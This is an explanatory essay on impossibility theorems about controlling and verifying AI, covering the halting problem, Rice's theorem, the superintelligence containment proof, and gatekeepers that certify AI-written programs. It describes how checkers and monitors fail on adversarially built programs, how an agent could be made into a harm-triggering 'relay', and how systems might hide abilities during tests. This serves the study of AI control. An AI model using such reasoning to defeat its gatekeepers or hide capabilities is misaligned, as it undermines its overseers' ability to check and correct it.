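# Impossibility results on controlling advanced AI, aligning it with human values and aggregating preferences

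## What an impossibility theorem says, and the terms needed to read one

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method can meet all of a stated set of requirements in every case within a stated class. Logicians and economists proved the best-known ones between the 1930s and the 1950s. Researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, have since applied these theorems and proved new ones about three tasks: controlling advanced AI systems, giving them objectives that match human values, and combining the preferences of people who disagree. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed just over forty such results in *Impossibility Results in AI*, hoping that knowing them would narrow the search for methods that work.

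For example, counting is enough to prove that no compression program can shorten every file and still let a second program always restore the original. Take files of three bits, where a bit is a 0 or a 1. There are eight such files, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty string. A program that shortens all eight files must therefore turn at least two of them into the same string, and the restoring program, given only that string, cannot tell which file it came from. The same argument works for any length, since there are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings. It applies to every compressor, however clever, because it doesn't depend on how the compressor works.

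The theorem holds, but compression is still a solved problem for most purposes because practical methods give up one of the theorem's requirements. ZIP, which people use every day, doesn't shorten every file. It shortens files that contain repetition, as text does, and lets the others grow slightly (the method inside it adds at most five bytes for each 65,535 bytes of input). Photo and music formats often give up exact recovery instead.

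The theorems about AI have the same parts as the example about files: a class of cases (in the example, all files of n bits), a list of requirements (the result must be shorter and the original recoverable), and a proof that no method meets all the requirements in every case. Physicists call this kind of result a no-go theorem. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of such results, describes one as a set of assumptions that cannot all hold together with the predictions of a theory, so at least one assumption must be given up.

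Getting the parts exactly right is harder than it looks. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch (1989) counted over a hundred impossibility proofs about networks of cooperating machines and insisted that a proof needs two separate descriptions, one of the problem and one of the methods allowed to solve it. One of her own results shows why. She and two colleagues had proved that no protocol can deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets if the packets carry a limited number of distinct labels and, in the best case, each message needs only a bounded number of packets. The second condition looked like a technicality. Other researchers then found a protocol that works and breaks only that condition. It is impractical, because it needs more packets for each new message and keeps getting slower, but it showed that the impossibility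 depended on the second condition.

### "No method for every system" and "no method for this system"

The counting argument shows that every compressor fails to shorten some file, but not that a single file defeats every compressor. Which file fails depends on the compressor. For example, a compressor designed to turn 101 into 0 shortens that file but fails to shorten some other one.

Readers of AI theorems often confuse the claim that no method can certify every system with the much stronger claim that a particular system cannot be made safe. Most of the proofs support only the weaker claim. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but grants that a program which plays tic-tac-toe can be verified line by line and is completely controllable. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, likewise concedes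 that general results about the worst case do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a passage Yampolskiy quotes that calling a friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design of a mind, so a single counterexample refutes it. He also notes that people use "impossible" to mean either that something has been proved impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that."

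The weaker claim still matters when an adversary chooses the case, since an adversary will look for a bad one. It also matters when nobody can tell whether the system in front of them is a bad case.

### Programs, policies and preferences

A program is a finite text in a fixed language that a machine carries out step by step. A question about programs is *decidable* if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program. Often only a weaker property is achievable. A set of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually accepts every member and never accepts a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. For example, the programs that at some point delete a certain file form a confirmable set, because a procedure can run any program and accept it once the deletion happens. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares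 such a procedure to a smoke alarm, which settles the matter only when it rings.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. Two programs with different code can follow the same policy. A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions with numbers, and engineers train or build an agent to maximise that score. A *utility function* also assigns numbers to outcomes, but it represents what someone prefers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes without numbers. It can record that a person prefers tea to coffee but not by how much, and this missing information matters a great deal when combining the preferences of several people.

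These terms are enough to state a definition of alignment and test it by hand. Yampolskiy quotes one from Worley. Let H(x) be the utility a human assigns to option x, and A(x) the utility an AI assigns to it. The AI is aligned with the human if, for all options x and y, H(x) ≤ H(y) implies A(x) ≤ A(y). In words, the AI never ranks two options in the opposite order to the human. This definition has two consequences that Worley probably did not want. An AI that is indifferent between all options counts as aligned, because A(x) ≤ A(y) then always holds. And wherever the human is indifferent between two options, the AI must be too, because the condition applies in both directions. Worley explicitly wanted the AI to be free to have its own preferences where humanity has none. A theorem about "alignment" in this sense would therefore concern something rather different from what most people mean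 by the word.

A *worst-case* guarantee holds in every case of the class, including one that an adversary picks, while a *probabilistic* guarantee may fail with some small probability. A lower bound that applies to the first kind may not hold for the second. Lynch describes a family of tasks for n machines arranged in a ring, where any algorithm that is never wrong needs on the order of n log n messages, even if it uses randomness. If the algorithm may occasionally be wrong, a number of messages proportional to n is enough.

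Learning theory builds on guarantees of the second kind. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, apply it to alignment by breaking a person's intention into many specific requirements, training a system on some of them, and asking whether its success carries over to requirements it was not trained on. They work out how much independent evaluation is enough to give rigorous evidence that it does. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether the chosen requirements capture the intention and when learning will carry over.

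Mathematics does not settle whether a probabilistic guarantee is good enough, because that depends on the stakes. Yampolskiy wants guarantees that hold in the worst case, as in cryptography, and argues that there is no such thing as partial safety when human extinction is possible. He and Brcic take a milder position in their survey, concluding that nobody can ever prove a system 100% safe but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. They leave open how strong a guarantee is enough.

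### Control, safety and alignment in the survey

Brcic and Yampolskiy define control and safety in terms of states of the world. System A has *control* over system B if A can influence B so as to reach the states A desires. *Safety* for A means never leaving the set of states A desires. They note that control does not guarantee safety, because people in control often make unsafe choices.

Their definition of *alignment* is less familiar and describes a stable partnership. A group of systems is aligned when each member benefits at least as much from working together as it would if any subset of them acted out of self-interest. In the more common usage, which Großmann follows, an aligned AI acts according to human intentions or values. An AI could do that and gain nothing from it, so a result proved for one sense does not automatically apply to the other.

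The survey also adopts Yampolskiy's four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

- Under *explicit* control the car carries out the literal command. It stops at once, in the middle of the highway if that is where it happens to be.
- Under *implicit* control it applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
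- Under *aligned* control it works out what the passenger probably wants, which may well be a restroom, and pulls in at the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control it doesn't wait for the request. It stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Each step down the list moves some judgement from the passenger to the car. Yampolskiy argues that neither people nor an AI can be in charge with both control and safety, because people may give dangerous orders, and putting an AI in charge means that people are not. This is an argument rather than a theorem, and in it Yampolskiy only briefly considers the two middle cases, where the passenger still gives the order and the car supplies only part of the judgement. According to the survey, Yampolskiy's proof of uncontrollability covers only explicit control, and the status of the other three kinds is open.

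### Five mechanisms

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems by why the goal is impossible. They attribute most of them to a mismatch in size, like the one between the eight files and seven strings above.

| Mechanism | Why no method succeeds | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | A finite system of rules has to settle more questions than it can reach | No procedure predicts, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
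| Indistinguishability | Different hidden facts produce the same data, so more data does not help | Some machines have internal states that their inputs and outputs never reveal |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many different explanations | Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every learning method does equally well |
| Tradeoffs | Each requirement is attainable, but not all of them together | Arrow's theorem on voting rules |
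| Intractability | A method exists but needs more time or memory than anyone has | Checking simple properties of some neural networks |

The impossibility in the last row depends on a very well supported but unproven conjecture. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, is that no such algorithm exists.

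Only some of the results on the survey's list are proven. A proof derives its conclusion from stated assumptions by steps that a sceptic can check. A proof sketch gives the main idea but leaves out steps that might fail. A conjecture is a claim that people believe on other grounds. The survey's main table includes all three and distinguishes them in a column headed "Proven". Arrow's theorem is marked as proven without qualification. Goodhart's law, roughly the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it, is marked as not proven, as is the thesis that nobody can write down morality as a complete code. Five entries are marked as proven but "not rigorous". They include the uncontrollability of AI, with the note "under degenerate conditions", and the survey's own three new results, which it labels as proof sketches.

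The unproven entries may turn out to be false. Lynch reports that her intuition about which way a result would go was wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues once tried to prove that n processes need a shared memory with at least n possible values to share a resource fairly. This seemed very likely, but studying why each attempt failed led them to an algorithm that needs only about n/2 values.

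### Three questions to ask of a theorem

What does the theorem assume? Which cases and methods does it quantify over, that is, include in its "every"? Which weaker demand does it not rule out?

People tend to skip the last one, although much of the useful work happens there. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), an essay on no-go theorems, observes that few scholars gave up on fair voting procedures after Arrow's result, and that most changed an assumption or the goal instead. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *310 impossibility proofs*, Lynch similarly remarks that developers who learn their goal is impossible usually keep trying, because they can settle for a solution that works with "sufficiently high probability". Lynch adds that the theorem may then at least make them state more clearly what their system does.

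Pérez-Acle's theorem is convenient to practise on. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper works from a finite rulebook, and every permission must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. According to the theorem, no such rulebook permits all and only the programs that never perform a forbidden action.

The theorem assumes a programming language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time or memory, and it assumes that permissions need checkable evidence. Without the second assumption, the rule could be written as "never perform the forbidden action", which is short and exact but provides no procedure for checking it. The theorem quantifies over all programs in the language and all checkable rulebooks, so it gives no probability that a deployed agent will do harm, and Pérez-Acle says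 it should not be read as giving one. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficulty comes from programs built to cause it, not from typical ones. This finding is somewhat reassuring if the assistant only makes mistakes, but much less so if it may be working against the gatekeeper.

The gatekeeper can weaken the demand by setting a time limit and judging only what a program does within it. Every such question is decidable, but a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit to check some programs.

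## Why no procedure can check every program for harm

Without a time limit, a gatekeeper has to judge everything a program might ever do. No procedure can do this correctly for every program. The proof uses an older result about the *halting problem*, the simpler question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

### The halting problem

Textbooks usually credit the result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) partly supports an earlier claim that Martin Davis named the problem, and apparently first stated it, in a 1958 book. Turing knew a proof by 1953, when he explained one to the computer scientist Christopher Strachey in a railway carriage. Strachey forgot the details and came to suspect that the proof was long or complicated, but it fits in a short letter he later wrote to *The Computer Journal*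 (Strachey, 1965), which gives essentially the following argument.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. Given the text of any program, it always finishes and outputs "stops" if the program would stop and "runs forever" if it would not.

1. Write a program P that contains a copy of the checker and applies it to the text of P itself.
2. If the checker answers "stops", P goes into an endless loop. If the checker answers "runs forever", P stops.
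3. So if the answer is "stops", P runs forever and the checker is wrong.
4. If the answer is "runs forever", P stops and the checker is wrong again.

The checker has to give one of these answers, and both are wrong, so it was not perfect after all.

P can carry out the first step without containing its own complete text. For example, it can take the text of a program as input, use the checker to find out what that program does when run on its own text, and then do the opposite. Running P on its own text produces the same contradiction.

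The checker that P contains is wrong about P, but a different checker may well classify P correctly. Adding P to a list of exceptions doesn't fix the original checker, because the corrected checker is a new program, and the same method produces a new P that it gets wrong. Every checker that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, a list of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible.

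The programs that stop form a confirmable set, because anyone who runs one for long enough will see it stop. The programs that run forever don't form a confirmable set, because a procedure that eventually accepted all of them, and only them, could be used to decide the halting problem. One could run it alongside any program and wait until either the program stopped or the procedure accepted it, but no procedure can decide the halting problem.

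### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that the difficulty extends to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem covers every property of programs that is both semantic and non-trivial. Two programs behave the same if, on every input, they either give the same output or both run forever. A property is *semantic* if, whenever a program has it, so does every program that behaves the same. It is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

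Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs in a language that can express any computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) states the theorem in terms of sets of programs. If a set includes every program that behaves the same as one of its members, it is decidable only if it is empty or contains all programs.

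The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. For example, suppose an algorithm can identify all the programs that double every number they are given. To find out whether some program A stops on input i, we can write a new program that takes a number x, runs A on i, discards the result, and then outputs 2x. The new program doubles every number if A stops on i, and never outputs anything if A runs forever. The algorithm's verdict on the new program therefore shows whether A stops on i, without anyone having to run the new program.

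The same argument works for properties other than doubling. If a program that always runs forever lacks the property, any program that has the property can replace the final step. If a program that always runs forever has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead, and an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

"Has fewer than 100 lines" is not a semantic property, because adding 100 blank lines to a short program removes the property without changing the program's behaviour. Anyone can decide this property by counting lines. "Stops within 100 steps" is not semantic in Rice's sense either, because a slow program and a fast one can give the same outputs. Running the program for 100 steps decides this property for any given input.

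"Never harms anyone" is a semantic property only under certain conditions. Rice's theorem is about outputs, while a program that drives a car acts on the world as it runs, so its output has to include every command it sends to the car. The surroundings must also stay fixed, since the same code may kill someone on a road and harm nobody in a simulator. Rice's theorem also requires that some program in those surroundings be able to do harm. On a computer with no connection to anything, perhaps no program could hurt anyone. The property would then be trivial, and a checker that always answers "harmless" would be right.

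*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a preprint on governing AI systems, states these conditions correctly: the programs must come from a language that can express any computation, and the rule must be a non-trivial semantic property. It then lists content filters among the tools that cannot work in general, but that follows only if the content is code that somebody will run. Whether a finished text contains an insult may be hard to judge, but it is not a question about a program's behaviour.

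### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to *superintelligence*, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. The paper models it as a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which represents the state of the world. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Containment therefore requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm humans.

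The proof that no such procedure exists uses a program named HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine T (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) and an input I for T. HaltHarm first runs T on I, without contact with the outside world. If that computation ends, HaltHarm runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

If T runs forever on I, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine. So HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T stops on I. Anyone with a working Harm procedure could apply it to HaltHarm, with T and I as the input, to learn whether T stops on I. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Therefore, no procedure can decide harm for all programs and inputs.

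The result is striking because Alfonseca and colleagues make assumptions that strongly favor the controllers. They suppose that a perfect box holds the AI while experts test it, so it can't persuade anyone to release it. They also assume that people can write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, and that checking does no harm.

The proof doesn't need a full definition of harm either, only one routine that everyone agrees is harmful. Franco and Gershenson say explicitly that they leave "dangerous" undefined and assume a single example of a dangerous program, because Alice may consider a program safe if it damages Bob but not her.

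Computers can simulate any program, but the simulation may never end, and no method can tell in every case whether it will. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it states that strict containment requires simulating the superintelligence, and that this is impossible. Haider defends the theorem in the same terms in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. The theorem is also broader than this explanation suggests, because it rules out checkers that analyse the code without simulating anything.

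The result so far concerns all programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine, that its inputs include everything such a machine could run, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They infer that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem.

This step is weaker than the proof before it. Suppose a program reads a description of any Turing machine, simulates it, and displays the result on a screen. The program's language may contain a harmful operation, but the program never calls it. If the display is harmless, a reader can establish from the code that the program is safe on every input. HaltHarm is hard to judge because it does harm only after an arbitrary computation ends, not merely because it can run arbitrary computations.

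### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that people may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because no algorithm can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. They rely on Rice's theorem, which they state as the claim that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable. This is false as stated, since the number of internal states is a non-trivial property and anyone can count them. The theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on what a program does. The mistake doesn't matter much here, because displaying superintelligence is such a property.

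The larger difficulty is that Rice's theorem concerns procedures that judge every possible program correctly, and people rarely recognise intelligence that way. They learned that chess programs had overtaken the best human players by watching the two compete. Suppose superintelligence means beating the best people at each task on a long but finite list, with a clear test of success for each. The programs that meet this definition form a confirmable set, because one can run a program on the tasks and accept it once it has succeeded at all of them.

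No general method can confirm that a program will never pass the test, because a program that has done nothing remarkable so far may still pass later. This matters for systems that might hide their abilities during tests, but it is much narrower than the claim that people would not know when superintelligence had arrived.

### Checking one program instead of all of them

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied to the paper soon after it attracted press coverage. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the proof but objects that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Engineers have also verified far larger programs, including an operating system. The reply compares this with mathematics, where no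 procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

I think the objection is correct, but it needs one refinement.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses a single fixed program, HaltHarm, and varies only its input. No algorithm can tell, for every input, whether HaltHarm will do harm. A gatekeeper who has to approve or reject HaltHarm as a whole can still decide easily, because it plainly does harm on some inputs.

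Whether one fixed program does harm on one fixed input is always decidable, because the answer is either yes or no. Either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" must be right about that case, even though both are useless as checkers. Working out which one is right can still be very hard.

Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which remains unsettled. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can currently certify that it is safe. CSER remarks that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The Goldbach program shows that this effort can be small, although hardly anyone would write such a program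 by accident.

Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar comparison with busy beavers, which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible, for their number of states, before stopping. No algorithm can identify them all. When the paper appeared, about 40 machines with only five states remained unresolved, and they reasoned that a superintelligence would be even harder to judge because it is so much more complicated. The analogy can also count against their conclusion. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, using methods suited to each kind.

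The theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that nobody has proved that launching a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day, confident that they are not in one of the troublesome cases. Any reason to worry more about a superintelligence must therefore come from something other than the halting problem, such as what it can do or how little people understand how it works.

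Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that 100% guarantees are out of reach, but Rice's theorem and the containment theorem rule out only a guarantee from one checker that covers all programs. A complete proof about one program is still possible in principle, although it would cover only the code and the stated definition of harm, and not, for example, a hardware fault.

### Systems that nobody designed for verification

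Defenders of the containment theorem reply that verification succeeds because engineers restrict what they verify. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification, mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. A superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. They assert that it could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change under the restrictions that verification needs. They do not prove this, though it may turn out to be true.

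Haider quotes a blunter version from Klein that goes too far. Klein holds that nobody can verify the safety of a system built to surprise people, simply because of what "unexpected" means. But behaviour can be unexpected in one respect and predictable in another. A chess program may surprise its programmers with every move, and they can still prove that it never makes an illegal one. For an AI that acts in the world, the hard part is finding a rule that is as easy to state as the rules of chess and also excludes the harm people care about.

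CSER suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Franco and Gershenson point out that developers now build agents that do. A language model on its own performs a bounded computation for each piece of text it produces. An agent combines the model with a computer, so the model can write programs, have the computer run them, and read the results, often without direct human supervision.

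Franco and Gershenson illustrate what this combination allows with a "relay", an agent that runs a program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. If the first program is general enough, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the relay will run the dangerous one. The relay corresponds to HaltHarm, and its first program to the Turing machine. They add that a correct table of the unsafe inputs below any fixed length must exist, because there are only finitely many such inputs. But no algorithm can produce these tables for every length.

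Real agents are not relays, and the result does not show that any deployed agent is uncheckable. But it does make CSER's distinction between particular and arbitrary programs harder to rely on. An agent that follows instructions could become a relay if a user told it to run some program and delete the company's files if the program finished. Although the developers would have settled the agent's design, an adversary could still choose the program it ran. The agent could refuse all such requests without working out whether the program finishes, but it would also refuse some harmless ones.

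A proof about a program may no longer apply once the program rewrites itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The preprint adds that this does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

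The defenders' practical recommendations are fairly modest. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people will at best have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* does not include this concession. The error rate depends on which programs are being judged, and a rate measured on typical programs is a poor guide to the rate on programs written by an adversary. Haider would put resources into monitoring systems as they run, human oversight, and formal verification as an imperfect check. But the theorem gives no reason to settle for an imperfect check on a component small enough to prove correct, such as the code that cuts off an agent's network access.

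## What can still be certified when programs, time or verdicts are limited

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must judge what every program does, over unlimited time, and always answer yes or no. Developers can drop any of these requirements by building only kinds of programs they know how to check, judging only what a program does within a time limit, or letting the checker reject programs it cannot decide.

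### Programs that always finish

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, restrict the programs. They argue that safety should follow from a system's design rather than depend on checking an arbitrary finished system. Their construction starts with a *judge*, a program that reads an input and an output and either approves the output or doesn't. They call a system aligned if the judge approves its output on every input.

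An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic in each layer, so it always finishes, however many layers it has. If the input is L bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and show the judge each result. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is rarely practical. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, has some 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a design that needs no advance check. The system shows each output to the judge before releasing it, and if the judge disapproves, the system releases a stock reply that the judge accepts. The system therefore never releases an output the judge disapproves of, whatever the network computes. The design works with any network that always finishes, provided that the judge also finishes and that every input has at least one acceptable reply. The last condition may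 fail outside chat applications, since a car that is about to crash may have no harmless action left.

Loops cause more trouble because an agent calls its model repeatedly and may never stop. The judge also checks only one output at a time, so a judge that approves any payment below $100 would approve a thousand payments of $99. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. This guarantees that the loop ends, but the judge would still have to check the whole history to detect the thousand payments.

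To give the agent a reason to stop, they also propose subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time and eventually exceeds any possible reward. Unlike the counter, this penalty works only if the agent actually maximises the resulting score, which is the kind of fact the verifier was supposed to establish.

The paper's title overstates the role of halting. Pérez-Acle describes programs that finish on every input but are still impossible to check in general. Given a number n, such a program runs some machine for n steps, then answers 1 if the machine has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. Whether the program always answers 0 depends on whether the machine ever stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine. Exhaustive checking works for the neural network because it always halts and its inputs have a fixed length.

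Melo and colleagues leave open who writes the judge and what it should approve. They assume that somebody has already turned human values into a program, and they acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make a system aligned. The same construction with a bad judge would produce a provably misaligned system. For their example requirement, "the output is a number between 0 and 1", the judge is one line of code, but nobody has written one for "harms no one". The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how much less useful the stock replies would make a language model.

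### What evidence can confirm

When an agent may write any program it likes, the kind of rule matters. Pérez-Acle compares three:

- *Safety*: the program never performs one specified forbidden operation.
- *Confidentiality*: the program publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
- *Response*: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

He then asks whether some procedure could confirm every violation of the rule, and whether some procedure could confirm every case of compliance.

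| Rule | Violations confirmable? | Compliance confirmable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |
| Any of the three, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

Safety resembles halting, since running a program can reveal a violation but can't rule one out while the program keeps going.

With confidentiality, even violations can be impossible to confirm. Suppose the program has published a 0 in the run where the secret is 0 and nothing yet in the run where the secret is 1. It may be leaking the secret, or the second run may just be slower, which isn't a leak because Pérez-Acle's observer sees the published values but not the clock. Two different values in the same position would prove a leak, but not every leak takes that form.

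Running a program also can't confirm or refute that it responds to every input. An unanswered input may still get a response, and infinitely many inputs remain however many the program has answered. Duties to act are therefore harder to certify than prohibitions.

Evidence can confirm a claim about a program's visible behaviour only if a finite record can establish it and nothing the program does later can make it false. For example, a record can confirm that a program calls the audit routine on input 0, but not that it never bypasses the routine. Pérez-Acle advises writing rules of the first kind where possible. The rephrased rule may be weaker, however, because a program can call the audit routine and then misbehave.

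Prohibitions are easier to enforce while a program runs than to certify in advance. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a gate that checks each of an agent's actions just before it takes effect. The gate can enforce a prohibition by blocking the forbidden action when the agent attempts it, without predicting the attempt. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed", because it can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, but only for payments that can be delayed.

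### A time limit

A checker can always run the program up to the limit of T steps. Pérez-Acle adapts the halting proof to show that no always-correct checker is much faster in the worst case.

Suppose an always-correct checker needs far fewer than T steps. As before, we can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the checker finishes early enough for the program to do this within the T-step limit, the verdict is wrong. So the checker must take close to T steps on this program, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. The program stays short because its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

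Pérez-Acle tested this on eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and wrote a program to contradict each one. The gatekeeper that ran the program written against it for the whole limit was right every time, taking T + 1 steps for a limit of T. The other seven were wrong at every limit. One of these ran the program for half the allowed time, and another searched the code for the forbidden operation.

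A real computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, an enormous but finite number. If a program hasn't performed the forbidden operation after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so in principle we can determine whether it is safe. But for some programs, an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps, as well as roughly as much memory as the programs it checks.

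In the worst case, checking in advance and without error whether a program will perform a forbidden operation takes about as long as running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that blocks the operation. A learned filter that is faster must misclassify some programs or leave them unclassified.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, rather than writing them to contradict a checker, with 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but 30.2% of those with 24. For programs with 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none.

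Longer tests did not remove the errors about confidentiality. At every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle found that all of these errors at the limits of 1,024 and 4,096 steps had the same cause. The program published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was ahead whenever the test stopped.

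The low error rates for safety are encouraging, but they come from a favourable sample. Pérez-Acle excluded programs that his methods could not classify, and these probably include some of the hardest. Random instructions are also quite unlike code a capable AI would write.

The Goldbach program checked every even number up to about two million in its million-step test. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would also pass a much longer test. A similar program built on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

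### Rejecting some safe programs

In *conservative certification*, a checker can guarantee that it never accepts an unsafe program because it is allowed to reject safe ones. For example, if deleting a file is the only forbidden act and a program can do it only with the instruction DELETE, the checker could reject every program whose text contains DELETE.

| Program | Is it safe? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
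| Print 2 + 2 | Yes | Accept |
| DELETE the file | No | Reject |
| If 1 = 2, DELETE the file | Yes | Reject |
| Look for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and DELETE the file if one turns up | Unknown | Reject |

The gatekeeper wrongly rejects the third program, but this error is harmless. A better rule could accept that program by checking that 1 = 2 is never true. The gatekeeper will keep rejecting the fourth program until somebody proves the conjecture.

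A certifier that never approves an unsafe program can't approve every safe one. For any such certifier, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and deletes the file if it finds one. If the certifier approved this program, the program would delete the file and so be unsafe. The certifier therefore never approves it, and the program is safe because it never deletes the file. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four certifiers between 64 and 409 characters long. Each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its certifier. No certifier approved the program built for it, and none of the programs had acted after 100,000 steps.

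This matters less if the gatekeeper doesn't have to accept every safe program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes programs that a gatekeeper must accept from those it may accept. He proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can succeed exactly when some decidable set contains every program it must accept and no forbidden ones. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, the set only has to be confirmable. In both cases, the programs that a successful gatekeeper accepts form such a set, and any procedure that recognises such a set can serve as the gatekeeper.

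Some obligations are modest enough to meet. If the gatekeeper only has to accept two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, it can recognise them from their text. But making many programs optional doesn't always help. Suppose the gatekeeper must accept every safe program marked "urgent" and may refuse all the others. No gatekeeper can do this, because anyone can mark any program urgent, including all the hard cases.

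Conservative certification is therefore practical only when the useful programs fit into a class that a machine can check, as they sometimes do. For example, the Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core through a system named eBPF, whose verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

However, a crude rule can reject many acceptable programs. Pérez-Acle applied the rule "no forbidden operation anywhere" to every abstract machine of a few states. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the rule "publish nothing" accepted 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five. Machines this small are easy to classify exactly, so the wrong rejections came from the crudeness of the rules, not from undecidability. More refined methods settled whether a program was safe for 98.2%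 of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions, and made no errors.

### Every finite machine and every future version

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that a verifier can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but argues that a general AI needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might take. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to show that no algorithm can provide such guarantees in general.

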